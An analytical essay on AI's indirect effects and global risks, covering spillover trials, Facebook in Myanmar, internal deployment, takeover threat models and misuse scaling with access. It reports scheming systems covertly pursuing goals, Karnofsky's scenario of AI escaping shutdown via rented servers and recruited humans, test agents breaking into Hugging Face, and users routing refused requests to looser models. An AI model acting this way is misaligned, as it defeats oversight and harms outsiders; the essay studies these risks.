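| Drivers with the app | Cars on the side street | Minutes for users | Minutes for non-users | Direct effect (minutes saved) | Indirect effect (minutes saved) |
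|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 30 | – | – |
| 50 | 50 | 22.5 | 29 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 143 | 143 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 143 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 0 | 2.9 |

When 50 drivers use the app, their trips are 6.5 minutes shorter than non-users' trips and 7.5 minutes shorter than the 30 minutes the main road would have taken without the app. When 143 drivers use it, users and non-users take equally long, so comparing them shows no benefit, although everyone arrives 2.9 minutes earlier than they would without the app. About 86% of the time saved then goes to drivers who don't have the app, because there are more of them.

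Adoption by about 14% of drivers therefore produces the whole effect. Further adoption changes nothing because the app has no faster route left to suggest. The 14% figure depends entirely on how quickly these two roads fill up, and it would be different for other roads. It is a saturation point rather than a tipping point, because each diverted car adds a little to the effect and no change spreads by itself.

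The table also leaves out the people who live on the side street. They had no commuter traffic before, and now 143 cars pass their homes every morning, bringing noise, fumes and danger to children. Some of these residents may not drive or own a phone. Researchers who studied only drivers would conclude that the app helped users and non-users alike.

### Measured effects on non-users

To measure an indirect effect, researchers need a comparison group unaffected by other people's AI use. Vaccine researchers can create such a group by choosing at random first which communities will receive the vaccine, and then which people within those communities will get it.

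Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used a similar design in a month-long trial at a large public hospital in China. They randomly divided 179 doctors into an exposed group of 117 and an unexposed group of 62. Half the patients who booked online with an exposed doctor got access to a medical chatbot before their visit. If meeting these patients changed a doctor's habits, the doctor's other patients should also have received different treatment.

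The chatbot usually warned about medicines but recommended tests freely, and patients' treatment shifted in the same direction. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. But patients without access received much the same treatment from exposed doctors as from unexposed ones. After the trial, the two groups of doctors no longer differed.

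This is good evidence against a large spillover through doctors' habits when few patients use the chatbot. Exposed doctors completed 11,666 visits, and patients had used the chatbot beforehand in only 998 of them, or about one in twelve. Doctors might change their habits if most of their patients arrived with AI advice, which the trial did not test.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, found a possible benefit to non-users in a bargaining game. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. In each game, all three players could use the same kind of AI help: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on them or a delegate that made them. In games with a delegate, players who never used it to make an offer earned 21.6% more than players in an earlier experiment without AI. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates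 proposed better trades, which the other players could accept.

The evidence for this benefit is weak. If there were no real effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time (p = 0.054), or 16% after correcting for multiple comparisons. Players also chose whether to use the delegate, so those who refused may already have been better bargainers. Zhu and colleagues think this explains at least part of the result, because non-users gained nothing in games with an adviser, even though about as many good AI-assisted offers led to trades in those games.

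The same experiment shows how comparing users with non-users can mislead. Zhu and colleagues measured each player's gain as a share of the most that the group could have earned. In the delegate games, users scored 0.201 and non-users 0.218, both higher than the 0.179 scored by the players without AI. Comparing only users with non-users would make the delegate look harmful, because users scored lower.

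Other people's AI may also work against people who don't use AI. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded goods for the company's employees in a marketplace. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 people took part for a week, and that those with weaker agents got worse deals without realising it. The experiment did not test non-users, since everyone had an agent, but someone bargaining without one could plausibly face a similar disadvantage.

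*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some members an AI tool that wrote a letter tailored to a particular job. Employers could not see who had used it. Workers wrote only 16.8% of letters with the tool, but the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 51.8%. A carefully tailored letter had become a weaker sign of a good worker, and the correlation fell even for letters written without the tool.

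Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores instead, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. Some of the letters they counted as unaided may have come from other chatbots, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool appeared, so the true share of AI-written letters could have been well above 16.8%.

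*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same site to estimate who would lose if written applications told employers nothing. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able workers lost partly because they tended to charge more and could no longer show that they were worth it. The simulation is an extreme case, but in such a market able workers would lose even if they had never used AI.

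Researchers have paid less attention to bystanders than to people who share an assistant or receive messages from one. Chen and colleagues' review of AI assistants covers 58 studies and 118 risks to users or other people. Of the 123 roles that other people played in these cases, only 23 involved no direct contact with the assistant. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118 risks, had only proposed one for 70, and had recorded none for the other 16. These counts do not measure how often harm occurs. Chen and colleagues selected studies that identified a risk and did not assess benefits, so their review cannot show whether bystanders gain or lose on balance.

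### Facebook in Myanmar

Trials that randomise groups work best when treating one person affects nobody outside that person's group. This is a reasonable assumption for doctors who see patients in separate rooms, but not for a country where rumours spread from one group to another. Facebook's role in the persecution of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, shows how serious indirect harm can be and how hard it is to measure.

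In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In the preceding years, military personnel using fake accounts, nationalist monks and ordinary users had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, whose ranking system favoured posts likely to attract reactions. In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for spreading hate and said that, for most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet.

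Fewer than half of Myanmar's people had Facebook accounts, but a Rohingya family could not have saved its house by staying off the site. The danger came from what other people read there and then did or tolerated, and in the end from soldiers.

How much the ranking system contributed is still disputed. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and contributed substantially to the atrocities. It based this on Rohingya testimony, the way the ranking rewarded reactions, and internal company research into the harm such systems can do. Facebook conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence, but this was an admission of poor moderation and doesn't establish how much the ranking contributed.

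There are good reasons to doubt that the ranking was decisive. The army had driven out more than 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. Violence in 2012 displaced more than 100,000 people at a time when few in Myanmar were online. The military also had a large audience of its own. In August 2018 Facebook removed accounts and pages, many linked to the army, that almost 12 million people followed. Many of those followers would have seen the posts even if the feed had been arranged by date.

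This history shows that the army could attack the Rohingya without Facebook, but not that Facebook made no difference in 2017. To isolate the effect of the ranking, researchers would have to compare Myanmar with an otherwise identical country where Facebook showed posts in date order, and nobody has come close to doing that. The United Nations mission regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar, and called for an independent investigation of how far posts had led to violence. The ranking probably spread hateful posts further than a date-ordered feed would have, because such posts tend to provoke the reactions it rewarded. Nobody knows how much of the violence, or of the public's tolerance of it, resulted from that extra reach.

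## Whether AI used by a few organisations can threaten the world

Myanmar's army could reach a mass audience because millions of people used Facebook. An AI system that only its developer's staff can use has no audience at all, yet several researchers argue that such a system could endanger the whole world. Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers use their most capable systems themselves before anyone else can.
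2. By running many copies of a system, a developer gains something like a large skilled workforce.
3. That workforce can produce better AI, ways to break into computers, or political and military power.
4. Outsiders may not find out in time to respond.
5. The developer, someone inside it or the AI itself can turn this advantage into control of events outside.

The conclusion needs all five steps, so it can be doubtful even if each one is likely. As an illustration, if every step had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, all five would hold about a third of the time. The evidence for some steps is much better than for others.

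### Whether developers use the best systems first

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced future systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released. The first prediction must be true to some extent, because a company can't sell a model it has never run. The more important questions are how long the company has the system before others do, and what its staff do with it in that time.

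OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model and gave access to only a small group of cybersecurity partners. Insiders may also use versions without the safety filters applied to public versions. An internal model can often access things that no customer's model can, such as the code that trains its successors.

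Many researchers expect companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason for secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned limited computing power, since a chip that is serving customers can't be used for research at the same time.

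But ten interviewees also pointed to money as a reason for release. A startup founder argued that the leading companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and need growing revenue to persuade investors. The sample is small. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and referrals, which may have favoured people already worried about the subject.

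Delaney and colleagues think head starts have generally shortened since GPT-4, though companies seldom publish the dates. The evidence supports a head start of weeks or months. A secret head start of several years is much more speculative, and the rest of the argument weakens as the head start shortens.

### How large a workforce the computers could run

Once a developer has trained a model, it can run many copies at once. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagined a future system that could do any intellectual work a person can do remotely. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, Karnofsky calculated that its developer could reuse the training computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, even if no copy were cleverer than a human. But the calculation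 assumed that the system would arrive in about 2036, and relied on a forecast of what it would cost to train and run.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, made a similar estimate for a system that already existed, GPT-5. Their essay for the research group Epoch AI measures work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes:

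digital workers = tokens the models generate in a day ÷ tokens in one person's working day

Denain and colleagues estimated in two ways how many tokens OpenAI's models generated a day. The first was based on computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running models, and these could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers, that makes 20 trillion tokens. They combined the two and got a middle estimate of 19 trillion.

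The second number is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, but a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

| What counts as a day's work | Tokens | Digital workers |
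|---|---|---|
| A person's thoughts | 240,000 | About 80 million |
| Software tasks, at GPT-5's most efficient | 800,000 | About 24 million |
| Software tasks, at GPT-5's least efficient | 8 million | About 2.4 million |

Combining the methods gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, so the estimate gives only a rough sense of scale.

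The number of chips has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, about half of them for running models. That half is 1.8 times as many as Denain and colleagues assumed, so their method would now give about 13 million workers. The method would give about 25 million if OpenAI stopped serving customers and also turned over its research chips, but that would leave no chips for the experiments AI researchers need to run.

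Even the original 7 million is a lot of researchers. Denain and colleagues put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, many of whom don't do research. But 7 million is small compared with a world workforce of billions, so a developer with that many digital workers could not run the world's economy, though it might transform AI research.

The copies could not replace 7 million employees either, because the estimate covers only tasks that the model can do. Long tasks also use up computing power quickly, since an agent has to keep rereading what it has done. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of one recent generation of chips could write 20 billion tokens a second in response to short requests, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, in response to the long requests typical of demanding agent work. The article puts growth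 in capacity at 3.4 times a year and growth in demand at about tenfold, so paying customers will compete for every chip that a developer wants to use internally.

In a 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li estimates that the memory chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once. But Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers, although their share may grow. So the second step holds for a workforce in the millions, as long as "workforce" means one that is very good at some tasks and useless for others.

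### What that workforce could achieve

A few organisations using AI would most obviously use it for AI research, since better AI would then do better research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than OpenAI's human researchers, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

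Anthropic has similarly reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

None of these numbers measures how much faster AI is improving. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 times as many hours does not necessarily mean 3.1 times as much research, because one person can start several agents and leave them running. Use is also uneven. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) reports that most researchers used agents sparingly and hesitantly.

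OpenAI is cautious about the figures. Its supply of chips had grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and the company expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity.

Suppose agents do 80% of a research project ten times faster, while the other 20% takes as long as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is 3.6 times as fast. If the agents were infinitely fast, it would still take 20 days, a fivefold gain. To go faster than that, the company would have to speed up the remaining work, which might be choosing what to study or waiting for a large experiment to finish.

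Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would suddenly begin to improve itself without limit. They argued that AI development already relied heavily on AI, so automation would probably keep increasing gradually, and that more research doesn't always bring new ideas faster, because researchers crowd into popular topics. OpenAI's figures fit a gradual increase better than a sudden break, but the increase has been fast. In about a summer, agents went from doing less than people to doing three times as much. There is good evidence that AI speeds up large parts of AI research, but no evidence yet of a process that could carry on without people.

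Cyber capability is less speculative. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A company with such a model can, for a while, break into computers all over the world. This advantage shrinks as software makers fix the flaws, and Anthropic gave the model to its security partners to help with that. Still, Anthropic had a dangerous capability well before the public could use it.

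The work could also help someone seize political power. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government needs followers, and followers can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later buys. Or a few people could have sole access to superhuman help with weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power gradually.

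Sole access is the only one of these that could begin entirely inside an AI company. The others need an army or a government to have given AI real authority already. They could involve few users, but the institutions with the most to lose would have to trust AI a great deal. People with sole access would still have to turn their plans into weapons, money or supporters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers check their systems for hidden loyalties and share the strongest systems among several parties, so that no small group has them to itself.

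### Whether outsiders would find out in time

Delaney and colleagues explain that new laws in California and New York require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The laws set no minimum standard for the plan. A six-week internal period like that of Mythos Preview could also fall entirely between two reports.

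Charnock and colleagues find no standard procedure for the reports, and suggest that companies disclose how long agents run without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the EU's main AI law applies, partly because the Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market and systems built solely for scientific research.

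But a company of several thousand people isn't good at keeping secrets. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected staff to leak important advances, or companies to boast about them. OpenAI published its figures on research agents although no law required it to. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

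AI companies sometimes let outsiders examine their internal safeguards closely. A staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new weaknesses, so the company's own checks had missed them.

Even under better disclosure laws, a company can report only what it knows. Stix and colleagues worry about "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue goals that their developers didn't intend. If such a system were helping to train its successor or do the safety research, the staff might honestly report that all was well. A large secret project seems unlikely to stay hidden for years, but it is much more plausible that outsiders, and perhaps insiders, could miss an important change for a few weeks or months.

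### From the laboratory to the outside world

The last step in the argument is the hardest to defend, because factories, armies and power stations are outside the laboratory, as are the people whose cooperation any ruler needs. An AI system may design a new weapon in an afternoon, but somebody still has to obtain the materials, build it and persuade others to use it. Even enthusiasts accept this to some degree. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a powerful model working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but he concedes that the response time of the physical world might limit them.

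Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that power matters, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that a highly capable system doesn't automatically have it. They therefore want to keep AI from gaining power, using methods from other kinds of engineering. A program should have access only to what its task requires. Monitoring should alert people when it behaves unexpectedly, and a fail-safe should put it into a harmless state if it breaks down.

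Karnofsky thinks that a large population of AI systems could get round such limits if they tried. They could earn money by trading, rent servers in other people's names, and recruit human helpers with pay, threats or lies. Once they were running somewhere safe from shutdown, they could develop weapons or take over other computers. Karnofsky calls this speculative and sets aside why AI systems would want to do it. The possibility of hiring people answers the objection that software can't act physically. But Karnofsky doesn't show that enough people would help, or that governments would fail to notice the project as it grew.

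Wide use of AI gives a hostile system more ways to act, but it also gives everyone else more AI to defend themselves with. In Karnofsky's main scenario, AI is used throughout the economy and perhaps operates robots and weapons, so hostile systems would have far more tools they could use. Yet he thinks a world with little AI could in many ways be more dangerous, because one system could multiply without rivals. Nobody has measured whether the added danger or the added defence is larger.

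An AI model may be dangerous while it is still only on its developer's own computers, according to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals of its own, perhaps even during training. An unsold car, by contrast, threatens hardly anyone, so crash tests before sale make sense for cars. METR instead compares AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strict security long before anyone has a product. It also objects that companies impose these risks on people who don't know about them and haven't agreed to them.

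This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, but some of the disagreement is over what "deployment" means. If it includes internal use, an employee who misuses an unreleased model is using a deployed one. A thief also has to run a stolen model to do much harm with it. The rest of the disagreement is about whether slow adoption of AI by hospitals, banks and factories protects anyone from these dangers. It does little against theft or hacking, because neither requires the victim to use AI. It is a better defence against a system that would need control of factories.

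Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this. They accept that an agent might escape from an obscure user and copy itself, but they treat that as a separate problem. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because armies already have the weapons that AI companies lack. Putting AI in charge of those weapons would remove most of the physical obstacles to the fifth step, even if no member of the public used AI.

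In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had not chosen to use those agents, so the break-in shows that a system can harm an outsider while its developer is still testing it. It is far weaker evidence about global harm, because breaking into one company's computers is much less than controlling a power grid or an army, or keeping control once people start to fight back. OpenAI could also still stop the work. It reports that it temporarily shut down part of its training system on 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its own research computers, and paused some training of its newest models for two weeks.

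### Whether delaying release adds to the danger

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post on a blog of the AI Futures Project, argues that delaying a model's public release to test it for longer can backfire, because the company's staff go on using the model to build a better one. If the first model has bad goals, or serves only a few people, it may pass those goals or loyalties on to its successor. The successor might do damage only after its release, months after the company made the mistake of using the first model to build it.

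Delaying a model's public release also leaves everyone else less prepared. People learn what AI can do largely by using it, so when public models are far behind internal ones, governments, safety researchers and rival companies are judging from out-of-date models. METR gives the example of a model that can make perfectly realistic fake photographs. It is easier to misuse if only the developer knows it can do this, because other people don't know to be suspicious of photographs.

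The main example in *Beware delaying public deployment* is Anthropic's model Mythos. By late June 2026, Anthropic had been using versions of it for four months without a public release, and the post argues that the company should have released it soon after training. Anthropic had a serious reason not to, because the abilities that help defenders find flaws would also have helped attackers. The post accepts that delay probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term. It adds that early release has another drawback, plausibly the largest, which is that competitors can use a public model to speed up their own AI research.

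A developer could inform people without releasing the model to the public, by publishing test results or letting outside researchers and officials try it. According to the post, this would bring some of the benefits, but only full release shows what a model can really do and makes the public pay attention. That is plausible for a chatbot that anyone can try at home, but less convincing for a model whose most important skill is finding flaws in operating systems, because a few hundred specialists could judge that skill better than a few hundred million users.

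*Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively concludes that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal use. This is the strongest part of the case, because delaying only public release does nothing about a danger that begins inside the company. But slowing internal use one model at a time is hard. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but OpenAI found that an increase for its other models offset about 85% of the drop.

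## How the risk of misuse grows with access

While an AI system stays inside one company, only the company's staff or a thief can misuse it. After release, anyone who can open an account or download a file can too. The risk then depends on how many people could use a capability (access), rather than how many have made it part of their work (adoption). A hospital may take years to adopt a model, but someone who wants its help with an attack can start the day it is released.

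Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly, but they don't count on this to prevent misuse. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They think the danger depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand attacks. Adoption figures are therefore a poor guide to the risk of misuse, because a model that very few people use could still be dangerous if anyone can get it.

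### A simple model

Suppose that *N* people have access to a capability, and that each has the same small probability *p* of using it to cause a catastrophe in a given year. If they act independently, the probability that at least one of them does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| People with access | P if *p* is one in a million | P if *p* is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
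| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 million | Over 99.9% | 63% |

While P is small, it rises in proportion to the number of people with access, so a hundred times as many people means a hundred times the risk. Access does not become dangerous at any particular number of people. The risk passes 50% at about 693,000 people in the middle column and 69 million in the last.

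*p* depends on several conditions. A person has to want a catastrophe, have or acquire the skill, obtain the materials, and get past safeguards such as policing and a model's refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 has the intent, one in ten of those can acquire the skill, one in five of those can get the materials, and half of the rest get past the safeguards. Then *p* is one in a million. If AI allowed three in ten to acquire the skill instead of one, *p* would triple, and the risk from a million people would rise from 63% to 95%.

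Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the necessary expertise in biology. Amodei fears that AI will supply it, and that if enough malicious people have an easy way to kill millions, one of them eventually will.

A *p* of one in a million is much too high for the models people have used so far. At that rate, the 700 million weekly users that Bengio and colleagues count would cause about 700 catastrophes a year, but Transformer reports that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened. If 700 million people go a year without causing a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that their average *p* is below about one in 230 million. That limit applies only to the models and safeguards they had, and a more capable model could raise *p* for everyone at once.

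### Where the assumptions fail

People don't act independently. Some work in groups, which can pool money and skill. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), several biosecurity specialists gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995. People also face the same safeguards. Suppose that a million people use a model with a filter that has an even chance of holding. Each person's chance of causing a catastrophe, *p*, is zero if the filter holds and two in a million if somebody publishes a way round it. The overall chance of at least one catastrophe is 43%, compared with 63% if each person independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. The expected number of catastrophes is one in both cases, because there would be two on average if the filter failed.

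*p* also varies from person to person. Suppose that only ten of the million users are dangerous, and that each of them has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 65%, almost the same as before, but keeping the model from those ten people would remove all of it. Vetting users could therefore reduce the risk much more than limiting their number, if anyone could identify the ten.

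The order in which people get access also matters. If a company starts with a few thousand vetted security specialists, the early users are safer than later ones, so a first year without serious misuse is little evidence that a public release would be safe. Determined attackers may instead be among the first to sign up. If all ten attackers were among the first 10,000 users, the risk would reach 65% when only 1% of the million had access, and giving access to the other 990,000 would not increase it.

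Defenders get access too, which can lower *p* as *N* rises. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face was under attack, it asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it turned to GLM, a Chinese model it could run without those restrictions. But if access grows a thousandfold, defenders have to cut *p* to a thousandth of its value to keep the risk the same. If they cut it only to a fifth, the risk in the middle column of the table still rises from 0.1% at a thousand people to 18% at a million.

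### Release by well-meaning developers

The same formula applies to the unilateralist's curse, a problem that involves no malice. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who all want to serve the common good. Any one of them can take an action that affects everybody, and each takes it if they estimate that its value is positive. Their estimates contain independent random errors. If the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include at least one agent who overestimates its value enough to go ahead. The group therefore acts too often, even though no individual is biased towards acting.

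In their example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action to be good. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

For AI, the agents in the unilateralist's curse could be developers deciding whether to publish a model that anyone can download. There may be only a handful of them, but one mistaken release could raise the number of potential attackers from a few thousand to many millions. Developers don't fit the curse's assumptions exactly. They read the same research, so their errors are probably correlated, which weakens the curse. They also earn money and prestige from releasing models, which makes release more likely but is a separate effect from the curse.

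Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each agent reduces its willingness to act alone by enough to remove the group's bias. Agents could pool their information, demand stronger evidence before acting, or accept a majority vote. The vote might include everyone the action would affect, not only those able to take it.

Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge an objection to their own principle: much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the principle on these grounds. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of defiance better than its failures, and that past societies may have had too much conformity for other reasons. The historical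 record is too mixed to settle the general question. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a closer comparison may be Thomas Austin's release of a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, which he expected to do little harm.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The misuse formula gives the chance of a catastrophe but not its size. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers both. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

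- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems of coordination.
- People have diverse motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

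Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability is the part of the hypothesis closest to the formula. It is a technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly cause devastation. The more damage a single attack does, the harder the technology can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people could build a crude nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because one successful attack would be enough.

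Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It would be very hard to refute because it specifies no date or technology, so even a century without catastrophe would be compatible with it. Researchers can test the narrower question of whether AI is making such attacks easier.

### Evidence from biology

Researchers call the extra help that AI gives a person "uplift". It is large for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people without biology training difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the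 models' safeguards.

Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

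That trial does not rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, and with so few successes they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models are also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations with the AI and found that it had often given wrong advice. Some failures that had looked like a lack of hands-on skill were partly caused by the models' mistakes, several of which 2026 models no longer make. A repeat of the trial today could well find more uplift, though better advice cannot replace all practical experience.

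Sceptics point out that an attack requires many steps. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera notes that an attack with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed less than 1% of the time, and argues that help with a few steps would leave the odds extremely low. If AI raised the chance of success to 90% on three of the seven steps, any one attacker would still probably fail, but the overall chance of success would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%. Across many attempts, almost six times as many attacks would be expected to succeed.

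Developers of downloadable models sometimes test only whether a new model adds to the danger from those already available. Reflection compared its model Beam with an existing one, Kimi K3, by asking novices to write a plan involving a dangerous virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial was too small for statistical significance. If every developer compares its model with the latest release, each new model can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing.

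The known cases of suspected misuse mostly involve trained scientists. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disrupted. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a dangerous animal virus. Safeguards restricted the researcher to weaker models, and Anthropic judged that these models had given only limited help. In another, users reached Claude through a relay service that sent refused requests on to models with looser rules, so a safeguard on one model may only divert a persistent user to another. Anthropic banned the service, but it came back under new identities.

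### Evidence from cyberattacks

A cyberattack needs no laboratory and few materials, so *p* depends more on skill, which AI can supply. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, advanced models carried out complex attacks on simulated company networks, from finding weaknesses to taking extensive control. Simulated networks may lack a real company's defenders and monitoring, but the break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can also get into real systems.

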